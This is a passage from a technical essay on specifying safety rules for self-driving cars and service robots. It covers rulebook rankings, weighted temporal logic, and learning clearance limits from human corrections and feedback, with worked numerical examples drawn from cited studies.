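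The 2024 experiment is not strong evidence against such tools, because its participants had to think of the trajectories themselves. But a generated example may be as unhelpful as one a person draws. For the made-up rule, the software could return the detour along row 8, which would only reassure the user.

Hurley and colleagues suggest showing people varied trajectories that barely satisfy a rule, which software can find by looking for low robustness. This should work well when a threshold is slightly wrong, but it may not work when a requirement is missing, because robustness depends only on the written rule. The made-up rule doesn't mention the red player, so a search for barely compliant paths is not especially likely to find the one along row 6.

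Another approach is to let software write the formula and have people answer questions about behaviour. In the usual version, the program sometimes proposes a complete formula, which the user must confirm or refute with a counterexample. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) points out that non-experts may lack the skill to do this, which fits the results from Lincoln Laboratory. It proposes "distinguishing queries" instead. As the name suggests, such a query could show a behaviour that one possible formula allows and another forbids. For the made-up rule, the program could show the path along row 6 and ask whether it is acceptable. The user would then judge only one trajectory, not everything the rule allows.

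## Ranking traffic rules when they conflict

Two rules can conflict even when everyone interprets both correctly. In SAFE-SMART, the regulators had to choose between the speed limit and the lap time. They put safety first, but that decision never became part of the specification. A rulebook records such decisions. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how nuTonomy, a self-driving car developer, used rulebooks to specify how its cars should behave.

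### Degrees of violation and an order of priority

Each rule in a rulebook assigns a trajectory a number, which is zero if the car obeyed the rule and grows with the seriousness of the violation. (Robustness uses the opposite sign, with negative numbers for violations.) The simplest version of a 45 km/h speed limit would score 1 for any speeding, but this score would not favour a short period of speeding over a long one when the car has to speed. Censi and colleagues prefer to measure how long the car speeds, or to multiply that time by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. They never rule out a trajectory as infeasible, because the car must still take one when every option is bad.

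The rules also have an order of priority. One rule can rank above another, two rules can share a rank, or the authors can leave their relation open. This order on rules produces an order on trajectories. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, y violates some higher-ranking rule more than x does. In symbols, x is at least as good as y if

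for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ ranked above r with r′(x) < r′(y).

Trajectory x is strictly better than y if x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x. When all the rules form a single ranking, the better trajectory is the one that violates less the highest-ranked rule on which the two differ. When the rulebook does not rank two rules against each other and each trajectory does better on one of them, it may not determine which trajectory is better, and the manufacturer is free to choose.

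In one of the researchers' tests, the order of the rules determined which vehicle the car hit. Two vehicles suddenly appeared to the planner about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. At 9.5 m/s and with braking limited to 3.5 m/s², the car needed 9.5² / (2 × 3.5), or about 12.9 metres, to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planned path swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path left more room to brake. When the rulebook ranked avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault above avoiding those that others caused, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way. Censi and colleagues argue that engineers should not choose such priorities, and that national regulations should set them after a public debate.

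### A van that blocks the lane

Suppose a delivery van has stopped in a car's lane and its driver is unloading beside it. A solid line separates the lane from oncoming traffic, and the road ahead is clear. The rulebook has four rules, and the car has three options.

| Rule, from highest to lowest | Wait | Cross the line with care | Squeeze past in the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
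| Clearance from people (metres too close) | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| No crossing a solid line (metres driven over it) | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Make progress (seconds of delay) | 600 and rising | 10 | 5 |

Squeezing past ranks last because it is the only option that violates the clearance rule. The first rule on which waiting and crossing differ is the solid-line rule, and waiting violates it less, so waiting is strictly better. The ranking ignores the delay, so the car would wait whether it lasted ten minutes or ten hours, although most people would accept a careful crossing.

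A weighted sum has the opposite fault. If each second of delay adds a penalty point, the car will eventually cross the line, but after a long enough wait it would also accept a collision. A sum can reproduce a ranking in one case, where each violation counts once, however long it lasts. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for self-driving software, gives each rule a weight of 2 to the power of the number of rules below it. A trajectory's score is the sum of the weights of the rules it violates. For the van, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Waiting violates only the progress rule and scores 1. Crossing the line scores 2 + 1 = 3 and squeezing past scores 4 + 1 = 5, because both also cause some delay. Each weight exceeds the sum of all those below it, so no combination of lesser violations can outweigh a greater one.

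### What each repair costs

Censi and colleagues define three ways of extending a rulebook: ranking two rules that had no set priority between them, merging rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule at the bottom. They prove that none of these reverses a strict preference between trajectories. That is reassuring for a regulator whose rulebook a manufacturer wants to extend, but it also means none of the three can get the car past the van, because the fault is a strict preference for waiting. Any repair has to overturn a preference that people had already approved, so they need to validate the revised rulebook again.

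The most obvious fix is to add an exception, such as "do not cross a solid line unless a stationary vehicle blocks the lane and nobody is coming". Whoever writes the exception then has to define "blocks", because a van queuing at a red light is also stationary, as is a school bus that drivers are forbidden to pass. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, describes a framework by Manas and Paschke that adds layers of exceptions to a set of base rules. One advantage is accountability, since the car's log can record that it broke a rule under a permitted exception. The survey also points out that a ranking itself creates exceptions wherever a higher rule overrides a lower one. However, the ranking creates no exception for passing a van that blocks the lane, because making progress ranks below not crossing the solid line.

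Engineers could instead tolerate small violations, for example by ignoring the first 15 metres driven over the line. The careful crossing then counts as no violation of that rule, and the car goes round the van. But the car will also cross the line for 15 metres to pass a slow tractor and save one second, since any gain in progress now justifies a crossing that short.

Ignoring small differences between trajectories would be worse. Suppose differences of up to 10 metres do not count, and three trajectories travel 0, 8 and 16 metres over the line, with delays of 60, 30 and 10 seconds. The 8-metre crossing beats staying in the lane, and the 16-metre crossing beats the 8-metre one, because their delays are shorter. But staying in the lane beats the 16-metre crossing, because the 16-metre difference does count. Every option loses to another, so the car has no best choice.

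Another option is to add a rule to the ranking. In their own example of an obstacle in the lane, Censi and colleagues rank a "blockage" rule highest, and a trajectory violates it if the obstacle stops the car. If such a rule ranked below clearance from people but above the solid line, the car would go round the van without passing too close to the driver. But it would pull out at once, even if the van was about to move off.

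A version that tolerates more delay gives the line and the delay equal rank and adds their penalties, at, say, 5 points per metre over the line and 1 point per second of delay. Crossing scores 5 × 12 + 10 = 70 points, so the car crosses if it expects to wait longer than 70 seconds. Someone again has to choose an exchange rate, but only between distance over the line and delay. No delay can justify a collision or a close pass, which makes this the most attractive repair if the planner can predict how long the van will stay.

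### The Reasonable Crowd

In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) tested whether a ranking matches what people want by comparing it with drivers' judgements. They created 92 simulated traffic scenarios and 576 ways of driving through them. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 65 annotators watched pairs of videos and picked the one with more reasonable driving. Each annotator reported at least 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America and had passed a test with easy pairs. The annotators made 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair.

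More than nine in ten annotators agreed on 763 of the pairs. On 180 others, annotators split 60 to 40 or closer. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to combine the judgements into one score per trajectory, and took the higher-scoring trajectory in each pair as the right answer. The median annotator agreed with these answers 84.1% of the time, which gives an idea of how well any model could be expected to do.

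Experts had written 14 rules and ranked them without seeing the data. The car broke four rules on average and broke none in only about 4% of the recordings. The rulebook left 118 pairs undecided, mostly because it did not specify whether passing too close on the left was worse than on the right. Those pairs were decided using a small decision tree trained on the annotators' choices. The competing models used the same 14 violation scores but learned from the data how to combine them.

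| Model | All pairs | Pairs split 60–40 or closer | Pairs with over 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees voting) | 82.3% | 60.9% | 93.3% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 79.1% | 54.3% | 90.4% |
| Rulebook with decision tree | 78.4% | 57.4% | 86.8% |
| Decision tree alone | 76.4% | 56.5% | 86.4% |

The ranking and the weighted sum did about equally well overall, given a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points on each figure, but they failed in different ways. One pair had a drive in which the car hit a pedestrian and a drive in which it hit another vehicle. The weighted sum and the random forest both picked the drive that hit the pedestrian, while the rulebook and 29 of 34 annotators picked the other. About 14% of all pairs included a collision, so the learned models had not simply lacked examples of collisions.

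Even on pairs with over 90% agreement among annotators, the rulebook was wrong about 13% of the time, or on roughly 100 pairs. In one of these, the car either passed very close to a vehicle on its right or strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook ranks staying on the correct side above clearance from vehicles, so it favoured the close pass, and all 14 annotators disagreed. Helou and colleagues suggest learning from data how small a violation of a higher-ranked rule must be for the car to ignore it, but this would have the drawbacks described above.

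Other errors came from how the rules measured violations, not from how they were ranked. In one pair of drives, 33 of 34 annotators preferred the one in which the car came closer to a pedestrian on the road but drove much more slowly. The clearance rule already required more room at higher speeds, but apparently the increase was too small. In another pair, all 14 annotators preferred the drive in which the car did not change lanes to give someone off the road the required room.

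The study cannot settle the case of the van because it did not test how long people want a car to wait before it crosses a line. None of the 14 rules concerned progress, the scenarios had no traffic lights, stop signs or cyclists, and the other road users did not react to the car. Helou and colleagues also note that speed and comfort are hard to judge from a simulation.

### Grouping the rules

The rulebooks in nuTonomy's cars had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals". Someone has to decide the relation between the rules in each pair, and n rules form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so going from 15 rules to 200 would increase the number of pairs from 105 to 19,900. Censi's and Chang's teams both deal with this by ranking groups of rules.

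Chang and colleagues sorted 19 rules into seven groups, such as safety-critical rules, road compliance and passenger comfort. A user can then reorder whole groups. Progress could rank above road compliance for an ambulance on duty, and keeping a safe distance could rank higher for a car with weak brakes. On the Reasonable Crowd data, their standard order matched 80.9% of the answers. They left progress and comfort out of the test because of the limits of the data, and argue that including them would not have made the result worse because they rank lowest. That may be right about the score, but the van example gives reason to doubt that progress should rank so low.

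Choosing the best order separately for each scenario raised the match to about 86%. With 92 scenarios and apparently no comparisons held back for testing, part of that gain is probably a closer fit to the same data. One informative change came in scenarios where pedestrians walked up close to the car. The standard order favoured swerving away, but most annotators wanted the car to hold its course. The researchers suspect that people considered who had caused the lack of clearance, much as Censi and colleagues separate collisions by fault.

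One alternative wording of the same rules sorted nearby vehicles into front, left and right by the direction the car was facing instead of by its future path. This changed only 23 preferences, but in 251 cases a different rule decided the outcome. The deciding rule was therefore much less stable than the choice itself, though people often recommend rulebooks because that rule explains the choice.

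*DriveCombo* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts among two to five traffic rules, puts pedestrians' lives first, then emergency vehicles, officers on the scene, traffic lights, signs and road markings. Its ranking does not include progress. *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (2025) assigns numerical priorities to British and American traffic rules. These rules differ on matters such as turning at a red light, so an order tuned for one country may need revising for the other.

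*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) builds 25 ranked rules into a planner, but they check less than one might expect from 25 rules. Two measure how closely the car follows a recorded human drive, and the entries for turn signals and lane selection are placeholders that no trajectory can violate. Yielding to cross traffic has the same priority level as a limit on jerky acceleration.

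A planner may also create the conflict that the ranking must resolve. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car that starts to overtake a long truck on a two-lane road. The car breaks no rule at first, but by the time it nears a traffic sign, it can no longer avoid a violation. A ranking would pick the least bad option at that point, but a planner that planned further ahead would have kept the car behind the truck.

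### Weights that leave the verdict alone

Passengers may want different driving styles from cars that all obey the same rules. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, learn such preferences by attaching weights to an STL formula. For two requirements joined by "and", they multiply each margin by a weight before taking the smaller one:

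weighted robustness = min(w₁ × margin₁, w₂ × margin₂),

where both weights are positive. The weights do the job that the choice of units did for the delivery robot, and the method learns them from people's comparisons.

Suppose a car must keep a minimum distance from a pedestrian and stay below a speed limit, and consider three drives.

| Drive | Distance margin (m) | Speed margin (m/s) | Robustness with weights 1 and 1 | Robustness with weights 1 and 3 |
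|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Changing the weights can change which acceptable drive ranks first, but not whether a drive is acceptable. With equal weights, B scores highest. Tripling the weight on speed puts A first. C breaks the distance rule, and its score stays negative for any positive weights, because multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign, and the smallest of several numbers is negative whenever one of them is. The same argument covers "or", "always" and "eventually", so it holds for the whole formula.

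The weights are easy to misread, however. Raising the weight on speed helped A, the drive with the smaller speed margin. Among acceptable drives, giving a requirement a larger weight in an "and" makes its margin less likely to be the smallest, so the requirement counts for less.

Karagulle and colleagues tested the method on two simulated situations, a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing, with eight participants in each. Each participant compared 50 pairs of drives, all of which obeyed the traffic rule. The researchers learned weights from 35 pairs by trying 1,000 random settings, then used them to predict the choices in the other 15.

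| Method | Stop sign | Pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted STL | 77.0% | 91.4% |
| Bradley-Terry model | 75.7% | 88.4% |
| Support vector machine (a standard classifier) | 76.7% | 88.7% |

The differences are small and there were few participants, so the results show only that the weighted formula predicted preferences about as well as the alternatives. For the stop sign, participants answered the same questions twice, and all the methods did worse for people who changed their answers more often.

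The models trained for one participant differed more when the researchers tested them on pairs of one lawful and one unlawful drive. The Bradley-Terry model ranked the lawful drive higher in 40% of pairs and the classifier in 31%. After the researchers added 50 such pairs to the training data, these figures rose to 87% and 100%. Weighted STL ranked the lawful drive higher in every pair both times, but this was guaranteed because the formula that defined "lawful" also scored the drives. If a participant had preferred a rolling stop to a full one, the method would have had to treat that answer as an error.

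The guarantee is of little use when every option breaks a rule. Suppose one formula requires the car to avoid collisions, stay on its side of the line and arrive on time. Waiting behind the van makes the car late and crossing the line breaks the line rule, so both options have negative robustness and the weights decide between them. Because the weights trade violations off against each other, a long enough delay could score worse than a light collision, which cannot happen in a rulebook with collisions at the top.

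Random search may also miss the best weights. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, take logarithms to turn the products of weights and margins into sums that a standard optimiser can handle. They tested this on Formula 1 results at Monza, learning from three earlier races to predict the finishing order in 2025. With all the cars included, the method ordered 85.3% of pairs correctly, against an average of 78.8% for random search. When they removed the lap-time requirement from the formula, accuracy rose on the earlier races but fell to 64.7% on the 2025 race, so the choice of requirements affected accuracy more than the search for the best weights did.

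The way an engineer writes a formula can limit which preferences it can represent. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, take four trajectories whose margins on two requirements are (8, 1/8), (2, 1/2), (1/2, 2) and (1/8, 8). With the requirements joined by "and", adjusting the weights can produce only a few of the 24 possible rankings; the paper lists seven, though working through the weights gives six. No weights put both lopsided trajectories ahead of both balanced ones, so someone who prefers that order would look inconsistent. Joining two copies of the formula with "or" makes all 24 rankings possible, because each copy gets its own weights, and it does not change which trajectories are acceptable. Joining the copies with "and" does not help to produce the missing rankings.

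All these methods need an expert to write the formula first, and the weights do not change its thresholds. If a rule lets the car pass half a metre from a pedestrian and people want a full metre, their comparisons can make the wider pass more likely, but the narrower one will still count as acceptable.

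## Learning a safety limit from corrections, labels and comparisons

Weighted STL doesn't change the thresholds the expert wrote, so someone still has to find out what they should be. A patient may not be able to say in numbers how close a robot may come, but can push it away when it comes too close. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) learn a safety constraint from such pushes in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*. They use only the direction of each push, because people who push too hard can make a robot overreact.

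### A planner with an unknown limit

The robot uses model predictive control. At every step, it plans a short stretch of movement that keeps a cost low, such as its distance from the target plus the effort of moving, without breaking a constraint. It carries out only the first action of the plan, checks where it is and plans again. Normally an engineer writes the whole constraint. Here, the engineer writes only its form:

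g(ξ) = φ₀(ξ) + θ₁φ₁(ξ) + … + θᵣφᵣ(ξ) ≤ 0.

The planned trajectory is ξ, and the φ terms are features that the engineer chooses in advance, such as closeness to particular points in the room. The robot learns the weights θ₁ to θᵣ. A plan is acceptable if the sum is zero or less. A reward learned from comparisons has no fixed threshold separating acceptable plans from unacceptable ones.

The controller also adds a penalty that grows as a plan approaches the limit:

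penalised cost = cost − γ × ln(−g).

Here −g is the remaining margin. With γ = 1, a margin of 0.5 adds 0.7 to the cost, a margin of 0.1 adds 2.3 and a margin of 0.01 adds 4.6. The robot therefore stays a little inside the limit, and a larger γ keeps it further inside.

To learn from a push, the robot needs assumptions about why people push, and Xie and colleagues make two. The first is that pushes, on average, point in a direction that would lower the penalised cost under the person's own limit. Near an obstacle, such a push is mainly about safety, while far from any obstacle the person may just want the robot to get on with its task. The second is that people push while the plan is still acceptable to them, since correcting a car after it has crashed is useless. Each assumption gives an inequality that the true weights must satisfy, and the robot permanently discards all weights that fail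 either one.

The second assumption is stricter than the crashed-car example suggests, because the inequality applies to the whole plan, including movements the robot has not yet made. Someone who waits to correct the robot until its planned path runs into an obstacle has already broken the assumption, even if the robot is still at a safe distance.

### Six corrections for one clearance

Suppose the delivery robot has to learn a single number, the clearance it should keep from a patient. The patient wants 1.3 m, but the robot knows only that the answer is between 0 and 2 m. The robot always tries the middle of the remaining range.

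| Correction | Clearance tried | Patient's push | Remaining range | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 m | Away | 1.00–2.00 m | 100 cm |
| 2 | 1.50 m | Closer | 1.00–1.50 m | 50 cm |
| 3 | 1.25 m | Away | 1.25–1.50 m | 25 cm |
| 4 | 1.375 m | Closer | 1.25–1.375 m | 12.5 cm |
| 5 | 1.313 m | Closer | 1.25–1.313 m | 6.3 cm |
| 6 | 1.281 m | Away | 1.281–1.313 m | 3.1 cm |

Six corrections narrow the range to less than 5 cm. Starting in the middle matters because each correction cuts the range at the clearance the robot has just tried. If the robot started at 0.1 m, a push away would rule out only 10 cm of the range.

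Real patients would probably not correct the robot so reliably. A patient who wants 1.3 m may see no reason to pull closer a robot that stays 1.5 m away. Because the process ends when the person is satisfied, it could stop after one correction with a limit 20 cm wider than necessary. The later pushes also require implausibly fine judgement, since the last two clearances in the table are each within 2 cm of what the patient wants, and even 10 cm mattered little at the larger distances in the corridor experiment.

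### Twenty weights instead of one

With several weights, the remaining range becomes a region with as many dimensions as there are weights, and each correction slices part of it off. The robot fits the largest possible ellipsoid inside what remains and tries the weights at its centre. With r weights, where r is at least two, a correction leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/r of the region's volume. This gives an upper limit on the number of corrections:

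K = ln(volume of acceptable weights / starting volume) / ln(1 − 1/r), rounded up.

Nobody knows the volume of acceptable weights in advance, so engineers have to put in a deliberately low guess.

Xie and colleagues first tested this on a simulated pendulum with two weights to learn. With two weights, each correction removes at least half of the remaining area. The starting square had an area of 64, and the acceptable weights formed a circle of radius 0.02. They calculate that the method needs at most 17.28 corrections, but they seem to have left π out of the circle's area. Including π lowers the maximum to 15.6, or 16 after rounding up. The method needed 11.8 corrections on average, while a competing method that also used the strength of each correction needed 240. However, the corrections came from a program that knew the true safety limit and always pushed in a direction that satisfied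 the method's assumptions. Trying a random point in the remaining region took 11.9 corrections on average, so the ellipsoid made little difference with so few weights, although it gave more consistent results.

The guarantee is weak for the 20 weights used in the tests with people. Each correction is only guaranteed to remove at least 5% of the volume, so halving the range of every weight could take 271 corrections. After 16 corrections, 44% of the volume could remain, which is equivalent to narrowing the range of each weight by only 4%. Participants in the two games nevertheless succeeded after about 16 corrections on average, which the guarantee cannot explain. Individual corrections may have removed far more than 5%, and many settings of the weights were presumably good enough for the task.

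### Fifteen students, two games and a watering pot

The 15 participants were students at Arizona State University, 13 of them men. In one game, they used a keyboard to teach a drone to fly through a narrow gate. In the other, they taught a simulated robot arm to pass its gripper through a slot. The robots had only a rough estimate of how far ahead the opening was. Each participant played each game ten times. The drone had to reach its targets six times in a row without touching the gate. A trial failed if it took more than 25 corrections or the participant gave up.

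The same people then taught a real arm to carry a watering pot past a sink and pour water into the sink on the way. Each person did five trials, correcting the arm by pushing it with their hands up to 15 times per trial.

| Task | Trials | Success rate | Corrections in successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone and gate | 150 | 89.3% ± 7.7 | 15.7 ± 10.6 |
| Simulated arm and slot | 150 | 89.3% ± 11.2 | 16.5 ± 6.1 |
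| Real arm and watering pot | 75 | 84.0% ± 16.7 | 6.9 ± 3.3 |

The correction counts understate the effort involved because they leave out failed trials, some of which failed because they needed too many corrections. The real arm probably needed fewer corrections because many ways of pouring were acceptable and people could see the arm better than on a screen. Some participants were hesitant to push a real robot, which may have lowered the success rate.

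The pouring test measured success at the task more directly than safety. A trial succeeded if more than 50 g of water ended up in the sink. If the arm also poured 20 g on the floor, the trial still counted, provided the participant had already accepted the motion. Xie and colleagues justify the task by pointing out that a robot might pour something corrosive or toxic. For such a liquid, the amount spilled on the floor would be the figure to report. They sealed the pot's nozzle during training because the arm can break the safety limit while still learning it.

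In the drone game, the targets were higher than the gate, so the drone kept approaching the gate's top edge. The learned boundary matched that edge but not the bottom one. Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if someone puts a target below the gate, and suggest training with more varied targets. An auditor would also have to test with varied targets, because a learned limit is reliable only where people had a reason to correct the robot.

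### Limits that the candidates cannot express

The method can also give a warning when the true limit lies outside the starting region. Suppose the patient wants 2.5 m but the robot considers only 0 to 2 m. Every push is "away", and after six of them the robot's next guess is 1.98 m, almost at the edge. Xie and colleagues prove that in such cases the estimates approach the edge of the starting region as the number of corrections grows without limit. Because a real session has a limited number of corrections, the program checks whether the final estimate is within a small distance of the edge. A patient who wants 1.99 m would produce the same six pushes as one who wants 2.5 m, so the check can only indicate a likely problem. In the pendulum test, the program detected after seven corrections that the starting region was too small.

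The proof also assumes that some setting of the weights would match what the person wants. It therefore applies when the range is too narrow, but not when a feature is missing. If a patient wants more room when the robot is moving fast, and none of the features involves speed, no weights will be right. The patient may push the robot away at 1.5 m when it is moving fast and wave it closer from the same distance when it is moving slowly. The robot could then settle on a compromise in the middle of the range, where the check would find nothing wrong.

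### One wrong push

Wrong corrections were the main reason for failed trials. In one drone trial, a participant mistakenly pressed "up" at the start and never managed to get the drone back on course. The clearance example shows how this can happen. If the patient who wants 1.3 m mistakenly waves the robot closer on the first pass, the remaining range becomes 0 to 1 m. After that, the patient can only push the robot away, and its estimates approach 1 m but never pass it, because the robot has discarded all larger values. It ends up 30 cm too close. The program doesn't raise an alarm, because it compares the estimate with the edges of the original range, and 1 m is in the middle of that range.

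Not every mistake can have been so damaging. A person who gets one correction in 20 wrong would make 16 correct ones in a row only 44% of the time, yet about 89% of the game trials succeeded. With 20 weights, a wrong cut may still leave plenty of combinations that work. Xie and colleagues suggest relaxing the inequality slightly, so that a correction removes only combinations that clearly contradict it, or screening out suspicious corrections first. They haven't tested either remedy, and both would presumably require people to make more corrections.

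A correct push can also become wrong later. A patient who gets used to the robot may want less clearance after a week, and one who has been frightened may want more. The range can only shrink, so the robot would have to start again to follow such a change.

### Yes-or-no labels and comparisons together

Some rules concern the order of events, which people cannot easily express by pushing the robot. A hospital might require a robot that has been in an isolation ward to disinfect itself before it enters another ward. A program can learn such a rule by showing people sequences of events and having them label each one as acceptable or not, much as Bharadhwaj's auditors mark segments. It can also have them choose the better of two sequences.

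Shah (2026), in *Learning to Solve Long-Horizon Tasks with Formal Logic and Structured Feedback*, combines the two kinds of question to learn a finite automaton, a small state machine that accepts some sequences and rejects others. The comparisons have to respect the labels, which means that nobody prefers an unacceptable sequence to an acceptable one. One label can then settle several cases. Suppose a nurse labels this sequence unacceptable:

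isolation ward → ward A → disinfect → ward B.

She also says it is better than going from the isolation ward to ward A and ward B without disinfecting at all, so the program can conclude that the second sequence is unacceptable too. Similarly, anything better than an acceptable sequence is acceptable. But if the better of two sequences is acceptable, the program can't infer from the comparison whether the worse one is.

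This saves work only if comparisons are sufficiently easier to give than labels. With ten sequences, a person could simply give ten labels. If the program knew the full order from best to worst, it would need at most four labels to find where acceptable behaviour ends, but sorting ten sequences can take 22 comparisons. A method that asks only for the most useful comparisons can need fewer.

Shah compared the combined method with one that used only labels, on seven standard test automata. The two methods used about the same number of labels on the simpler automata, and the difference was larger on the more complicated ones. The number of questions rose with the rate of wrong answers. The method also asks people to confirm or reject complete rules, a task similar to one that participants in the Lincoln Laboratory experiments did badly.

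In comparative language feedback, a person watches the robot and says how a better trajectory would differ, such as "stay further from the bed". The comment gives a reason that a choice between two trajectories leaves out. A nurse who prefers a wide, slow pass to a closer, faster one shows only that the extra clearance is worth more to her than the lost time. If she watches the closer pass and says "further away", she identifies clearance as the problem. Like a push on the robot, her comment gives a direction without an amount, but she can also make it afterwards about a recording. The program has to connect her words to something the robot can measure, and "be more careful around him" could refer to distance, speed or noise.

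### Learning the task while enforcing a safety rule

People can also demonstrate a task and have the robot infer the rule. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025) learn an automaton from demonstrations and require it to obey a safety rule that a person has written in temporal logic.

The program begins with a tree in which each branch is one demonstrated sequence of events. It then merges points in the tree that seem to have similar continuations, which lets the resulting automaton accept sequences that nobody demonstrated. The program also counts how often the demonstrations took each path and treats the more common paths as preferred. This can be misleading if, say, porters usually took the east corridor only because decorators were working in the west one.

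One test used five demonstrations of a robot on a grid. The robot had to reach a charging station, and if it had been in water, it had to dry itself on a carpet before charging. With cautious merging, the program learned both requirements. It also learned that the robot must charge immediately after leaving the carpet, because it had done so in every demonstration that included the carpet. Given the same demonstrations but more aggressive merging, the program learned only that the robot must reach the charger, so a wet robot could charge without drying. The setting that controls merging has no known best value, and a user who picked the wrong one could lose the safety requirement.

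Watanabe and colleagues therefore wrote the safety requirement down. The robot must never enter lava, and after being in water it must visit the carpet or wait about ten steps before charging. They tried two ways of enforcing this:

- Learn the automaton first, then delete every path that breaks the rule. This is always safe, but it produced 13 states and distorted the learned preferences, because the program had to spread the probability of the deleted paths over the others.
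- Give each point in the tree a tag showing its status under the safety rule, such as wet or dry, and merge only points with the same tag. The result was a small automaton that kept both the task and the safety rule. The average error in its probabilities was about 22 times smaller than with the first method.

The guarantee applies only to the rule as written. Someone had to choose the ten steps, and the demonstrations could not show whether that is long enough for a robot to dry. Greenman and colleagues found that even experienced researchers make mistakes when writing such rules. The proof for the second method assumes that no demonstration breaks the safety rule. Checking this assumption could be an easy form of validation, because a conflict means either the demonstrator was careless or the rule forbids something people consider normal.

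### When people give feedback

All these methods depend on when people choose to give feedback or when the program asks for it. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) compared these two approaches in virtual reality. Participants sorted coloured objects in crates while a humanoid robot carried the crates back and forth, crossing the paths of two other robots. They rated the robot's behaviour by answering "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. One group could open the question whenever they liked, while the other had to answer it after every third crate the robot delivered to a conveyor belt. Afterwards, everyone filled in a questionnaire about how safe they had felt.

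The researchers recruited 48 people from their own institute, which specialises in AI safety. They excluded four who gave no feedback, leaving 23 in the voluntary group and 21 in the prompted group.

| | Voluntary | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of answers per person | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| Share of answers that were positive | 78% | 93% |
| Increase in the odds of a thumbs up for each extra unit of felt safety | × 2.9 | × 1.07 |

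The last row is calculated from the study's published estimates and uses the researchers' normalised scale. In the voluntary group, people who felt safer gave noticeably more positive answers. In the prompted group, answers had almost no relation to how safe people felt. The estimated difference between the groups is 1.0, with a wide 95% interval (0.13 to 1.9) that excludes zero. The extra prompts did not measurably increase participants' mental workload.

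The prompts may have come at the wrong time. They appeared just after the robot finished a delivery, which could put people in a good mood, and a close pass might have happened a minute earlier. A prompt right after each close pass might work as well as voluntary feedback, but the experiment did not test this. Coroiu and colleagues also suspect that the wording encouraged positive answers. The robots stopped automatically within a metre of anyone, so the distance was always "sufficient" to prevent a collision.

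When feedback is voluntary, silence is ambiguous. A worker who gives no feedback may be content, busy or too timid to complain. Xie and colleagues treat everything the robot does before an emergency stop as acceptable. That assumption is reasonable for a participant who is watching one robot closely, but it would be a poor one for a patient who is half asleep.

### People who disagree

Xie and colleagues motivate their method with restaurant customers who want different distances from a robot waiter, but each participant in their study taught a robot alone. When two people teach the same robot, the result can depend on who pushes it first, for example if it starts 1 m from a patient who wants it at least 1.5 m away and a hurried nurse wants that distance to be no more than 0.8 m.

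If the patient pushes the robot away first, the range becomes 1 to 2 m. The robot tries 1.5 m, the nurse waves it closer, and the range shrinks to 1 to 1.5 m. If the nurse waves it closer first, the range becomes 0 to 1 m. The robot tries 0.5 m, the patient pushes it away, and the range shrinks to 0.5 to 1 m. Both people want the same things in each case, but the final ranges do not overlap, and neither reflects a decision about whose wish should count for more.

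The robot could keep a separate range for each person, as in the restaurant example, but it would have to recognise people and would still need a rule for when the nurse is standing next to the patient. Using the more cautious person's range would settle that case, but a robot that keeps 1.5 m from the patient could never pass the patient in the 1.4 m corridor from the first section. The hospital would have to rank the patient's comfort against the delivery, as it would when writing a rulebook.

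### Comfort and stopping distance

A limit learned from people's reactions reflects the dangers they notice. Suppose a nurse is comfortable with a robot driving towards her until it is 0.8 m away. The robot travels at 1.2 m/s, needs half a second to react and brakes at 1 m/s². To stop, it needs

1.2 × 0.5 + 1.2² / (2 × 1) = 1.32 m.

A robot that starts braking at the distance a person finds comfortable will hit her. She cannot tell this by watching the robot, especially if it is carrying a heavier load than usual and so brakes more slowly.

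In the virtual-reality experiment, Coroiu and colleagues measured physical threat by how soon the robot would have hit the participant if it had stayed on course. They suggest that voluntary feedback was also more sensitive to this threat than prompted feedback, but the evidence is weak (estimated difference 0.16, interval −0.01 to 0.35). The published estimates even seem to suggest the opposite. In the prompted group, a thumbs up was slightly less likely after a more threatening approach, while in the voluntary group it was almost unrelated to threat. Voluntary feedback best reflected how safe people felt, but it may have been a poor indicator of how close they came to a collision.

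The safer arrangement is to let people's feedback tighten a limit but never loosen it below what physics requires:

clearance = the larger of stopping distance and comfortable distance.

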